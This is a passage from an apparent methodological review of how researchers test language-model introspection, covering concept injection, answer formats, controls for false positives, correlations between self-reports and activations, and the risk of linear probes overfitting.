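The last version doesn't obviously favor either answer, but a particular model may still tend toward one. The researcher therefore has to measure how often the model answers "yes" when nothing unusual has happened.

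### What each answer format can detect

Researchers can ask a model for a free description (open-ended elicitation) or for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a rating (structured elicitation). Free text can reveal things the researcher did not think to ask about. For example, when Macar and colleagues injected "irony", Gemma's response included a denial that it had detected a thought, but also a statement that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke. A yes-or-no question would have recorded only the denial. Structured answers are easier to score and usually have a known chance level, but they limit the model to the options offered, which was the weakness of the two-way test by Singh and colleagues.

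| Format | What it can detect | Typical bias | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Unexpected descriptions, and concepts that leak into a denial | Fluent text that borrows the prompt's vocabulary | Word counts or a judge |
| Yes or no | Whether the model reports a change | A trained "no", or a general push towards "yes" | Exact match, compared with runs without a planted state |
| Multiple choice | Which of several states the model reports | Favourite words, letters or positions | Exact match, with the options shuffled |
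| Rating | More or less of a state | One habitual answer, often near the middle | Correlation with the planted strength, or a table of answers at each strength |
| Token probabilities | Shifts too small to change the answer | Sensitivity to anything that moves "yes" or "no" | Difference in logits or probabilities |

The answer format can also affect whether a model reports anything. Requiring a "Detection: Yes/No" line suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen model.

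Word counts are easy to compute and apply the same rule to every run, but they ignore meaning, so "I notice no loop" counts as a "loop" report. Exact matching can reject correct answers, such as "felines" when the expected answer is "cats". Researchers therefore often use a judge, usually another language model, to read free text and decide whether it claims a detection.

The judge's instructions can affect the score. Hahami and colleagues used a "coherence" judge that failed any answer denying that the model had mental states or could introspect. The judge also checked whether the answer described the model's thoughts, a criterion poorly suited to the single-letter answers that their multiple-choice prompts required. This may be why the model scored only 24.2% when choosing between two concepts, where guessing would score 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model or the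 judge was failing for reasons unrelated to introspection.

Blind scoring means that the judge does not know whether a run had a planted state. Suppose an injection has no effect, and there are 100 injected runs and 100 ordinary runs. In each group, ten answers clearly claim a detection and 20 are ambiguous, such as "something may be slightly different". A blind judge who accepts half of the ambiguous answers will report 20% detection in both groups. A judge who knows the groups might accept 15 ambiguous answers after an injection and five without one. That judge would report 25% detection in the injected runs and 15% in the ordinary runs, a difference due entirely to the scoring.

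Macar and colleagues did not tell their detection judge whether a run had an injection, but their naming judge has to be given the injected word. A researcher can keep the naming judge blind to which runs had injections by assigning a word to each ordinary run, as if that word had been injected, and having the judge score those runs in the same way.

Multiple-choice questions need a random option order, because a model may prefer option 1 or the last letter. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen to choose from a numbered list of nine concepts and "no injection", and averaged over five shuffled versions. Shuffling does not remove a preference for particular words. With the informative document, Qwen picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, and 43.0% of the time on average across all nine injections. It picked "love" 38.9% of the time when that was the injected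 concept, and 4.8% on average. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 2.3 for "programming" and 8.1 for "love", so an answer of "love" was stronger evidence that the concept had been injected, even though Qwen identified it less often. These figures come from a late layer, read with the logit lens, and exclude the probability Qwen gave to "no injection".

The wrong options should come from the same set as the right one. Hahami and colleagues used the same nine wrong options, including "Apple", "Beach" and "Pottery", for every ten-option question. Some of the concepts they injected, such as "fibonacci_numbers", would stand out from that list even without an injection.

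An explicit option to report nothing is just as important. Without it, a model that detects nothing still has to name a concept, and with ten options it will be right one time in ten by chance. Including the option also shows whether the model will choose it. If the model picks "nothing" on 95% of ordinary runs and 60% of injected ones, the 35-point gap is a far better measure of detection than its accuracy at naming the concept.

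### Six questions about the same injections

In the first version of their study, from December 2025, Hahami and colleagues directly tested how much the question matters. They injected ten concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at four layers and three strengths, with two ways of computing each vector and two ways of applying it, for a total of 480 conditions for each of six questions.

| Question | Chance | All settings | Best setting |
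|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect a thought, and what is it about? | 0% | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| What concept are you thinking about? | 0% | 1.7% | 20.0% |
| Did I inject a thought about this word, or not? | 50% | 19.6% | 60.0% |
| Which of these two concepts is influencing you? | 50% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Which of these ten concepts is influencing you? | 10% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| How strong is the injection, on a four-step scale? | 25% | 18.3% | 70.0% |

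Hahami and colleagues note that the best result on the first question matches the 20% that Lindsey reported for Claude models. They conclude that performance collapses under closely related prompts and in multiple choice, but that the model can reliably classify an injection's strength.

The collapse is less clear once we adjust for chance. A simple adjustment is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

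The best result for the first question stays at 0.20. The third question gives (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), which is also 0.20. The two multiple-choice questions fall to 0.11 and 0.09. Each best setting covers only ten concepts, with one or two answers for each, so these differences could easily be noise. The averages over all settings are more reliable, and they are poor for every question, including the original. The study shows that the 20% result is fragile, but the choice of layer and strength may matter as much as the wording.

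The 70% for strength has a more serious problem, which is that every trial in the best setting used strength 9, so the right answer was always "moderate" (5 to 10). A model that always says "moderate" would score 100% in that setting without detecting anything. Over all settings, Llama was right 18.3% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. A model that always said "moderate" would be right a third of the time, because the study used only strengths of 4, 9 and 16, for which the right answers are "weak", "moderate" and "very strong".

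To show that the model can judge injection strength, the researchers would need to compare its answers across strengths. If it answered "moderate" on 70% of trials at strength 9 and on 65–75% at strengths 4 and 16, it would be favouring that answer regardless of strength. If it answered mostly "weak" at 4 and "very strong" at 16, its answers would be tracking the injection. The question also stated that an injection had taken place and offered no option for zero. None of the listed conditions omitted the injection, so the study cannot show how often the model would have given the same answers without one.

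### A signal in the token probabilities

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the effect of an injection from the effect of an informative prompt. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection, so the model could rely only on the traces left in the earlier tokens. They started the answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next token would be "yes".

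The informative document explained how attention carries earlier states forward and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. It opened with "You may have heard that you are unable to introspect, but this is incorrect."

| Probability of "yes" | No injection | Injection | Effect of injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.1 |
| Informative document | 0.8% | 39.9% | +39.1 |
| Effect of document | +0.6 | +39.6 | +39.0 |

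The document alone added 0.6 points, the injection alone added 0.1, and the two together added 39.7. The difference of differences is 39.0 points, so nearly all of the change depends on having both.

Ordinary sampling would miss the top row. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025), an earlier experiment on the same model, found that injecting "cat" without a document raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%. Sampling would require about 3,800 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, while reading the probabilities takes one run per condition. But the values in this experiment are coarsely rounded. For the injected run, "yes" and "no" add up to slightly more than 100%, so a study of very small shifts should save the logits at higher precision.

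The logit lens showed a much larger signal inside the model. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58–62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, much like the late suppression that Lederman and Mahowald found. But in Vogel's experiment the probability also rose in these layers without an injection, though less, so only the gap between the two runs is evidence of detection.

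Whether such a signal should count as a self-report is debatable. At 0.3%, the model still answers "no" 997 times out of 1,000. The probability shows that information about the injection reaches the output, much as a probe shows that it is present in the activations, but an answer of "no" does not report the injection. Studies that use token probabilities should therefore report the sampled answers too.

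### What did the informative document add?

The document also lengthened the prompt, which gave the steering vector more tokens to act on. Vogel tested for this effect by replacing the document with meaningless Latin filler of the same length. In another version, Vogel kept the document but gave the wrong location for the injection, a change that began as a mistake during debugging.

The last column below gives the odds of "yes", which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of anything else. I calculated them from Vogel's figures. Odds are easier to compare than probabilities when some probabilities are close to zero, because a given shift in the logit difference multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting probability.

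| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| Informative document | 0.757% | 53.125% | 149 |
| Same document, wrong location | 3.296% | 22.266% | 8.4 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 219 |

Vogel concludes that length alone did not cause the improvement, because "yes" reached only 4% with the filler. In terms of odds, however, the injection had at least as large an effect with the filler as with the informative document. Without an injection, the odds of "yes" were about 38 times higher with the document than with the filler. In this example, the extra length seems to have made the injection more effective, while the argument about introspection seems to have made the model more likely to answer "yes" whether or not there was an injection. The comparison covers only one concept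 and one filler text, so it is a reason to check both probabilities and odds but does not support a general conclusion about informative prompts.

The larger study also gives reason to doubt that the argument is essential. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues crossed four ways of describing the intervention with six document conditions, including the filler, a history of human introspection and a cheerful text about gardening. With a correct description of the injection, the informative document helped Qwen 32B most. But the best result, 84% accuracy, came from the filler with a vague question: "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" In the larger Qwen 72B, a correct description gave 55% accuracy without a document and 79–94% with any document, including the gardening text.

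Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the vague question may also be easier because it allows causal bypassing, since an injected concept is salient whether or not the model recognizes the injection. In their experiments, the wording that worked best for identifying the injected concept left yes-or-no detection at chance.

### Framing and steering in Dadfar's study

Dadfar compared the effect of wording with the effect of changing the activations. Llama 3.1 70B did the 1,000-observation task under a neutral or a "deflationary" prompt, with or without steering along the "introspection direction". Each of the four conditions had 50 runs. The outcome was the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters.

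| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 13.84 | 16.59 |
| Deflationary prompt | 10.50 | 13.55 |

Without steering, the deflationary prompt lowered the score by 3.34 (d = −1.17). Steering raised it, with a pooled effect size of 0.59, about half as large. Dadfar suggests that introspective content must pass through a "permission mechanism" that depends on context.

However, the steered runs varied more, which lowers Cohen's d. Measured in words, steering raised the score by 2.75 with the neutral prompt and by 3.05 with the deflationary one, so the effect of framing was only about 15% larger than the effect of steering. The neutral figure also excludes nine steered runs that got stuck repeating themselves, since repetition inflates a word count. A different steering strength would have given a different ratio. Even so, rewording the prompt changed the vocabulary about as much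 as steering the activations did.

We don't know which part of the rewording was responsible. The deflationary prompt describes the model as "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority", but it also differs from the neutral prompt in other ways. For example, the instruction to examine "your own processing" becomes an instruction to examine "what happens internally". Elsewhere in the paper, Dadfar quotes a stronger version of the deflationary sentence, which adds "definitely just" and "whatsoever". A cleaner comparison would keep the neutral prompt and add either the deflationary sentence or one of equal length that makes no claim about inner life, such as a sentence about the number of layers.

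Both prompts let the model report nothing, an option Dadfar included to reduce the pressure to comply. In some deflationary runs, the model used this option and produced nearly empty observations. But asking for 1,000 observations strongly suggests that there is something to observe.

The framing effect could mean that the deflationary prompt suppressed accurate reports or that the neutral prompt encouraged invented ones. The reports cannot be checked, because the experimenters planted no known state in the model. A simpler explanation than a permission mechanism is that a model told it is a pattern-matcher writes as if it were one.

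### Does an informative prompt reveal an ability or create an answer?

Suppose a model says "yes" to a question about injected thoughts 1% of the time, but 70% of the time after reading a document claiming that models can introspect. The increase could mean that reading the document overcame a trained denial of a suppressed ability, or that the model took its answer from the document.

Running the same prompt without a planted state is a control that tests whether the document reveals an ability or creates the "yes" answer. "Yes" should become common only after an injection if the document reveals an ability, but about as common without one if the document creates the answer.

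Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran this control on several models, and the same document had opposite effects. In Qwen 32B, false positives stayed at 0.8% while correct detections reached 39.9%. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it, because the probability of "yes" without an injection rose to 97%. The probability of "yes" after an injection therefore works out to about 73%. A study that tested only injected runs would have reported 73% detection, even though the injection made "yes" less likely. The same problem appeared in Qwen with a poetic text about salience, where the probability of "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one.

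The evidence for a suppressed ability is therefore good in Qwen 32B, and removing the refusal direction from Gemma also suggests one. In both cases, correct detections rose far more than false positives. The document clearly created the answer in Llama, although that model detected injections fairly well without it.

Passing this control shows that the "yes" depends on the injection, but the model may still be responding to something other than the injected thought. Injections also moved the answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, though not with the informative document, they moved these answers more than the answers about injection. Random vectors of the same length had an average effect of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors, so general disruption probably doesn't explain most of the shift. Pearson-Vogel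 and colleagues claim only that the model can report interventions involving particular concepts, which I think is about as much as the results support. They do not claim second-order monitoring.

### Choosing and fixing the prompts

Picking the best prompt after seeing the results makes chance look like ability. If a researcher tries 24 useless wordings on 20 yes-or-no trials each, at least one will get 14 or more right about three times in four. The choice of wording therefore has to come before the main run, on separate data:

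1. Write down the claim and the result that would count against it. For a claim about detection, that could be a "yes" rate no higher than on runs without an injection.
2. Draft five to ten wordings that each change one thing, such as the name for the planted state, the background document or the answer format. Remove supplied vocabulary, presupposed states and hints, and include an option to report nothing.
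3. Run every wording without a planted state, on each model. Set a limit on false positives in advance and discard wordings that exceed it. Sixty runs with no false positives are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.
4. Test the remaining wordings with planted states on a small set of pilot concepts, and keep those concepts out of the main run. Include filler of the same length for any added document, and unrelated questions with similar starting logits.
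5. Choose one main wording and at least two alternatives by a rule written beforehand, such as the largest gap between correct detections and false positives.
6. Save the exact text, including the system prompt, trial numbers and any words supplied at the start of the answer. Save the judge's instructions, the model version, the sampling settings, the rule for shuffling options and the rule for excluding runs, and put a date on the file.
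7. In the main run, ask every fixed wording with and without the planted state, hide the condition from the judge, and report the results for all of the wordings, including the ones that failed.

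## Comparing a model's self-descriptions with its activations

A researcher can use a correlational design to test whether a model's self-descriptions are related to its activations without planting a state in the model. The model describes itself in many separate runs, and the researcher scores each description, for example by counting how many times it contains the word "loop". The researcher then computes a number from the activations in each run and tests whether it correlates with the score.

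The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, r. For a word count x and an activation measure y in each run i,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose three runs contain 2, 4 and 6 "loop" words and have activation measures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.4, so r = 0.5. A value of 1 means all the points lie on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

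Anything that affects both numbers, such as output length, can produce a correlation without self-monitoring. If a model writes one "loop" word per 1,000 characters whatever it is doing, an 8,000-character run will have eight and a 2,000-character run will have two. The longer run will probably also have a higher peak activation because it has more tokens. Topic can also affect both numbers, since a text about storms may use more dramatic words and produce larger activations than a text about filing. Word choice creates a more direct link, because the activations at the word "loop" partly represent the word itself.

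### Word counts and activations in Llama 70B

Dadfar used this design on the runs in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing. After 50 runs, Dadfar counted words in five groups. The "loop" group included "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical", and the other groups centred on "surge", "shimmer", "pulse" and "void". Dadfar also measured the activations at layer 5 of 80 in six ways over the whole text. The measures included the highest norm, the variability of the norm, and spectral power, which is high when the norm rises and falls regularly.

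Another of the six was the autocorrelation of the norm from one token to the next. Norms of 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 have an autocorrelation of 0.5, while 5, 9, 5, 9, 5, 9 gives −0.83. A high value can result from the model looping, but also from a text that changes style halfway through, which could produce norms like those in the first sequence.

The correlation between "loop" words and autocorrelation was 0.44, with a p-value of 0.002. If the two were unrelated, about 2 in 1,000 studies would find a correlation at least this far from zero. The correlation fell to 0.38 without outliers and to 0.36 when Dadfar used the runs' ranks instead of their values. The average run contained only 4.4 "loop" words.

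The correlation of 0.05 in the descriptive control comes from 25 texts, five on each of five topics. These texts contained far more "loop" words than the self-examinations, 39 on average. The count of "surge" words correlated with the highest norm at 0.44 in the self-examinations, but a similar control using texts about ocean waves, financial markets and similar topics gave a correlation of 0.60. Dadfar rightly concluded that the "surge" result was not specific to self-examination.

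Dadfar also tested ten common words, such as "the" and "system", against five activation measures. Of these 50 tests, 16 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2.5 expected by chance. According to Dadfar, the significant results cluster on spectral power, where "the" reached 0.65. But with ten words, spectral power can account for at most ten of the 16 results, so at least six must involve other measures.

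The word "pull" had a correlation of 0.40 with autocorrelation, almost as high as the "loop" group. "Pull" is Dadfar's name for a single observation, and Dadfar dismisses its correlation, saying the word tracks the dynamics of the output by design. The same concern seems to apply to the "loop" result. If some runs label every line "Pull 211", "Pull 212" and so on, the repeated format could affect autocorrelation, and a more repetitive run could easily contain more "loop" words.

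The descriptive texts do not rule this out, because they seem to differ from the self-examinations in format as well as subject. The published example is an essay about a roller coaster. A closer control would be 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster. In an earlier behavioural study, Dadfar asked for 1,500 numbered observations of a forest at dawn as a control, but the models were closed, so Dadfar could not record their activations.

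### Does length explain the correlation?

Dadfar used the total number of "loop" words in each run and did not adjust for length. Dadfar argues that a model that examines itself more deeply writes more text and uses more introspective words, so length is a result of introspection, not a rival explanation. If that is right, adjusting for length would remove part of the real effect. But the argument assumes that longer runs involve deeper self-examination, which is close to what the study set out to show. A run can also be longer because an early token happened to lead to wordier sentences.

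Text length alone produced one of Dadfar's correlations. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, "resonance" words correlated with spectral power in one band at 0.45 (p = 0.001), slightly higher than the main Llama result. When Dadfar divided spectral power by the number of tokens, the correlation fell to −0.04. Dadfar also adjusted for length in the descriptive "surge" texts, but there the correlation barely changed (0.60 to 0.58).

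The standard adjustment is the partial correlation, which estimates how x and y would correlate among runs of the same length z:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The effect on r = 0.44 depends on how strongly length correlates with the other two quantities. These values are invented:

| "Loop" words and length | Autocorrelation and length | Adjusted correlation |
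|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The control words suggest that the last row is unlikely. The number of uses of "the", a rough stand-in for a text's length, correlated with autocorrelation at less than 0.32. If length also correlates with it at less than 0.32, the adjusted correlation can't fall below about 0.32, however strongly "loop" words correlate with length. But adjusting for "pull" instead could lower it to as little as 0.20, which would not be significant in 50 runs. Repetitive formatting is therefore a more serious rival explanation than length alone. Dadfar has published the scripts and data, so other researchers can calculate both adjustments.

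Dadfar also argues that if length explained the correlation, the descriptive texts should have shown it too, since they were longer and contained more "loop" words. But a correlation depends on how much the lengths vary, not on how long the texts are. If all 25 texts had been 10,000 characters long, length could not have produced any correlation among them.

### Comparing 0.44 with 0.05

Dadfar treats a significant correlation in one condition and a non-significant one in the other as evidence that the link is specific to self-examination. This does not show that the two correlations differ, because the non-significant one came from a smaller sample, which may have been too small to detect a real correlation. Dadfar doesn't report a test of the difference, but the published correlations and sample sizes are enough to calculate one. The calculations in the rest of this discussion of Llama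 and Qwen are not Dadfar's unless noted.

Correlations cannot go above 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided. Fisher's transformation corrects for this:

$$f(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.44 and n = 50, f is 0.472 and the standard error is 0.146. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.64. For the descriptive texts, with r = 0.05 and n = 25, the interval is −0.35 to 0.44. The test of the difference is

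$$z = \frac{0.472 - 0.050}{\sqrt{1/47 + 1/22}} \approx 1.6,$$

which gives p ≈ 0.10. If the true correlations were equal, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. With the rank correlations, 0.36 and 0.10, p is about 0.3.

The control was too small. Dadfar calculates that 25 texts give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53 or more. A true correlation of 0.44 would go undetected about 40% of the time. The study would have needed about 90 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.44 and 0.05.

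The mix of topics could also have hidden a correlation. Suppose two roller coaster texts have 40 and 50 "loop" words and autocorrelations of 0.525 and 0.625, while two knitting texts have 20 and 30 words and autocorrelations of 0.575 and 0.675. Within each topic, the text with more "loop" words has the higher autocorrelation, yet the correlation across all four texts is zero. A fairer analysis would compare texts on the same topic.

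### How many pairs were candidates?

Five word groups and six measures make 30 possible pairs in Llama. A researcher who tests all of them at the 5% level should expect one or two significant results by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0017 for 30 pairs. The "loop" result is borderline. Its published p-value of 0.002 is slightly above the threshold, but it is rounded, and a correlation of exactly 0.44 in 50 runs gives p ≈ 0.0014, which is below the threshold. The rank correlation, with p = 0.009, would clearly fail.

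Dadfar corrected for nine tests using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results. Two of the tests came from the ordinary Llama runs, four from steered runs and three from Qwen, and all nine passed. They did not include the "pulse" pair, which had a p-value of 0.038 before Dadfar adjusted spectral power for length, or the "resonance" pair that length explained. The "loop" and "surge" results would probably still pass if the correction covered all 30 pairs, with adjusted p-values of at most 0.03. Searching through many pairs is therefore not enough to explain these results.

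It is also unclear how many pairs Dadfar considered. Dadfar writes that the word groups came from the earlier study of closed models, before any activations were recorded, and that the words' meanings determined which measures they were paired with. But the methods section describes the groups as clusters of words that emerged in runs on the open models. The paper acknowledges that Dadfar did not preregister the groups or pairs.

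### The repetition on Qwen

Dadfar repeated the procedure with 50 runs of Qwen 2.5 32B and 25 descriptive texts for each word group. The last column shows the p-value for the difference between the two correlations.

| Model | Words and measure | Self-examination | Descriptive texts | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | "loop", autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Llama | "surge", highest norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
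| Qwen | "mirror", low-frequency spectral power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.002 |
| Qwen | "expand", low-frequency spectral power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.002 |
| Qwen | "resonance", highest norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The "mirror" and "expand" results are better evidence than any of the Llama results. Both differ significantly from their controls, and length probably doesn't explain them. When Dadfar divided spectral power by the number of tokens, the "mirror" correlation was still 0.60, while no control word exceeded 0.13. Format could still be a problem, because a numbered list that repeats a phrase every few lines could make the norm rise and fall slowly, which is what low-frequency spectral power measures. Qwen's self-examinations were repetitive, with an average of 71 "mirror" words each.

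The link between "loop" words and autocorrelation did not appear in Qwen, although Qwen also used "loop" words. Dadfar sees the different pairs of words and activation measures as different forms of the same principle. But we would also expect different pairs if the strongest correlations in each model had been selected from a larger set. A strict replication would have to choose "mirror" and low-frequency power in advance and test the link between them on new runs.

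Dadfar also tried to show causation by steering Llama along the "introspection direction" and comparing 70 pairs of steered and unsteered runs. Steered runs that gained more "shimmer" words also gained more variability in the activation norm (r = 0.36). Dadfar says this closes the causal loop. However, steering could have increased the variability and the "shimmer" words separately, and most pairs showed little or no change in "shimmer" words. It would be more informative to test, as Dadfar suggests for future work, whether autocorrelation is higher in the parts of a run where "loop" words appear than in the rest of that run. This would hold constant everything that differs between whole runs, including total length.

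### Numeric ratings and probe scores

In Dadfar's design, the same text provides both the self-report and the activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, measured the activations before asking for the report. They had Llama 3.2 3B hold 40 ten-turn conversations, each on a different everyday topic, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the human user. After each turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. They asked each question separately, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

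The most likely digit told them little. On average, the model used between 1.1 and 3.9 different digits, depending on the concept. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an average rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i)$$

If the model assigns a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating is 7.4. If the probabilities shift to 55% and 45%, the rating rises to 7.45, though the model would still answer "7".

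For each concept, the model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposing instructions, such as to be sad or to be happy. The difference between its average activations under the two instructions gave the probe's direction. A conversation's score was the projection of the activations onto this direction, averaged over the model's latest reply and five neighbouring layers.

Spearman's correlation (Pearson's correlation applied to ranks) between the ratings and the scores was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17, none of them significant. In the unsteered runs of a later experiment on the same model, the correlation was 0.80 for interest but only 0.27 for focus.

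Ratings and scores can both drift as a conversation goes on, which would create a correlation across turns. Martorell and Bianchi checked for this by looking at the first turn alone. The correlations were 0.52 for happiness, 0.55 for interest and 0.65 for impulsivity, all significant, so drift can't explain those results. The correlation for focus was 0.26 and not significant.

In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but 0.07 for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. Martorell and Bianchi also fit a rising curve that predicts the ratings from the probe scores, and report how much of the variation in the ratings it explains. The average share rises from 12% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 37% at 3 billion and 61% at 8 billion. These averages leave out two cases in which steering moved the rating the wrong way. With those cases included, the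 averages are about 9%, 37% and 46%. Martorell and Bianchi suggest that poor probes may explain the two cases, but we would also expect some such cases if a model could not report the state.

### Could the conversation text predict both?

One conversation was about a routine after a breakup, and another was about planning a murder mystery party. A reader would probably expect the assistant to sound more subdued in the first and might also guess a lower happiness rating. The model's rating could be based on the text of the conversation too.

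The probe scores may depend on the same features of the text. The instructions asked for "subdued, heavy, reflective wording" without exclamation marks in the "sad" examples, elaboration and follow-up questions in the "interested" ones, and minimal replies in the "bored" ones. A probe trained on these examples could detect the tone or level of detail of the latest reply, which is visible in the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi reduced this risk by using separately written statements to choose each probe's layer, but they acknowledge that the probes may pick up style or persona as well as emotion.

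Their other controls do not remove this problem. The topics already differ at the first turn, and a random direction is unlikely to track tone. Their statistical model gives each conversation its own average rating, which reduces the influence of topic, but the text also changes from turn to turn. Even the near-perfect correlations in the 8-billion-parameter model could mean that a larger model detects tone better.

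Martorell and Bianchi do not report a text-only baseline. One could give the conversations to a different model, ask it to predict the assistant's ratings, and use its predictions as z in the partial correlation. The original correlation of 0.68 would fall to 0.11 if these predictions correlated at 0.8 with both the happiness ratings and the probe scores, but only to 0.57 if they correlated at 0.5 with both. In the second case, the text (at least as that model reads it) would explain much less of the original correlation.

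Martorell and Bianchi's main reply to this objection is the steering test. They replayed the same conversations while pushing the activations along each direction, at strengths from −4 to +4. All four ratings rose with steering strength, by about 3.2 points for focus, 2.0 for interest, 1.5 for happiness and 0.5 for impulsivity. The text was identical at every strength, so it can't explain these shifts. They conclude that some privileged access is needed to explain the ratings, though they concede that part of the information could come from the conversation.

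The steering test shows that the ratings can depend on these directions, but not that this dependence produced the correlations in ordinary conversations. Steering also changed the scores by much more than they normally vary. Going by the published formulas, a strength of 2 adds 0.4 to the happiness score at each steered layer, before counting what carries over from earlier layers, while the standard deviation of the unsteered scores was only 0.11. If the effect of steering is roughly proportional to its strength, a difference of 0.11 in the score should change the happiness rating by no more than about 0.1 points. If the unsteered ratings change by much more than that as the score rises, most of the relationship must come from something else, probably the text.

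Steering could also raise a model's happiness rating without the model recognising its own state, since a push towards cheerful language may make a high number more likely after any question containing "happy". As a control, researchers could steer the model in the same way and ask it how happy the user is. If that rating rises just as much, the effect is not specific to the model's reports about itself.

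A researcher could also replay the same 40 conversations through both Llama and Qwen without steering, then correlate each model's ratings with its own probe scores and with the other model's. If Llama's ratings followed Qwen's scores as closely as its own, the shared text would be enough to explain the match. It would be much better evidence that the ratings depend on something inside the model if each model's ratings followed its own scores more closely, even after adjusting for the other model's.

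## What a small number of prompts can show

The Gemma pilot compared four prompt pairs, and Dadfar derived the "introspection direction" from two prompts. With so few prompts, a probe can fit almost any labels, and chance can produce large differences. Simple formulas show how serious each problem is. The numbers below are new calculations unless a source is named.

### Why a probe can fit any labels

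A linear probe fits its training data perfectly if its weights w and constant b satisfy one equation per prompt, w·h + b = +1 or −1, where h is the prompt's activation vector. Activation vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 numbers, so 40 prompts give 40 equations with 2,561 unknowns. These equations almost always have a solution, whatever the labels.

The toy model with two-number activations shows where this stops. A straight line can divide three points in all eight possible ways, unless the points themselves lie on a line. With four points it can manage only 14 of the 16 divisions. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In d dimensions, the number of ways to divide n points is

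$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i},$$

as *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) derives from work by Thomas Cover and others in the 1960s. If n is at most d + 1, this equals 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. Half of all labellings are still possible at 2(d + 1) points, or 5,122 for Gemma.

The formula gives the exact number only for points in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, but it can fail. If every prompt ends in "can", most current models give that token the same vector before the first layer, and no probe on that vector can separate the prompts. The vectors differ once attention has added information from the rest of each prompt.

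Real activations are usually separable too. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested small training sets from six datasets and found that a linear classifier could fit them perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained a probe on activations from Qwen3 8B, each made up of 4,096 numbers. There were only 48 prompts, half of them about politically sensitive subjects, and the probe separated the two halves perfectly at all 12 layers tested. But probes also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology, and from layer 3 onwards they fit randomly shuffled labels just as well.

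### Testing the probe on new prompts

Regularization discourages a probe from relying on large weights. Ridge regression, which Frank used, minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where y is the label, +1 or −1. With a single activation of 2 and a label of 1, the best weight is 2/(4 + λ). At λ = 0 the weight is 0.5 and the probe's score is exactly 1. At λ = 4 the weight is 0.25 and the score is 0.5. The score has shrunk but still has the right sign, so the prediction is still correct. Regularization can help a probe on new prompts, but it does not make training accuracy informative.

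Cross-validation measures a probe's accuracy on prompts it has not seen. The researcher divides the prompts into groups called folds, trains the probe on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. In Frank's experiment, accuracy with shuffled labels dropped to about 50% under cross-validation, while accuracy with the real labels was 73–100% across eight models.

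Both prompts in a matched pair have to stay in the same fold. Suppose there are 20 pairs, each on a different topic, and topic affects the activations far more than self-reference does. If "I am a pastry chef" is in the test fold while "Robin is a pastry chef" is in the training set, the most similar training prompt has the opposite label. The probe will tend to predict that label, and accuracy can fall well below 50%. Near-copies with the same label can inflate accuracy if they are split across folds, because the probe can succeed by recognising them. With 20 pairs in ten folds, each round should train on 18 complete pairs and test on the other two. Prompts that share a template should also stay in the same fold.

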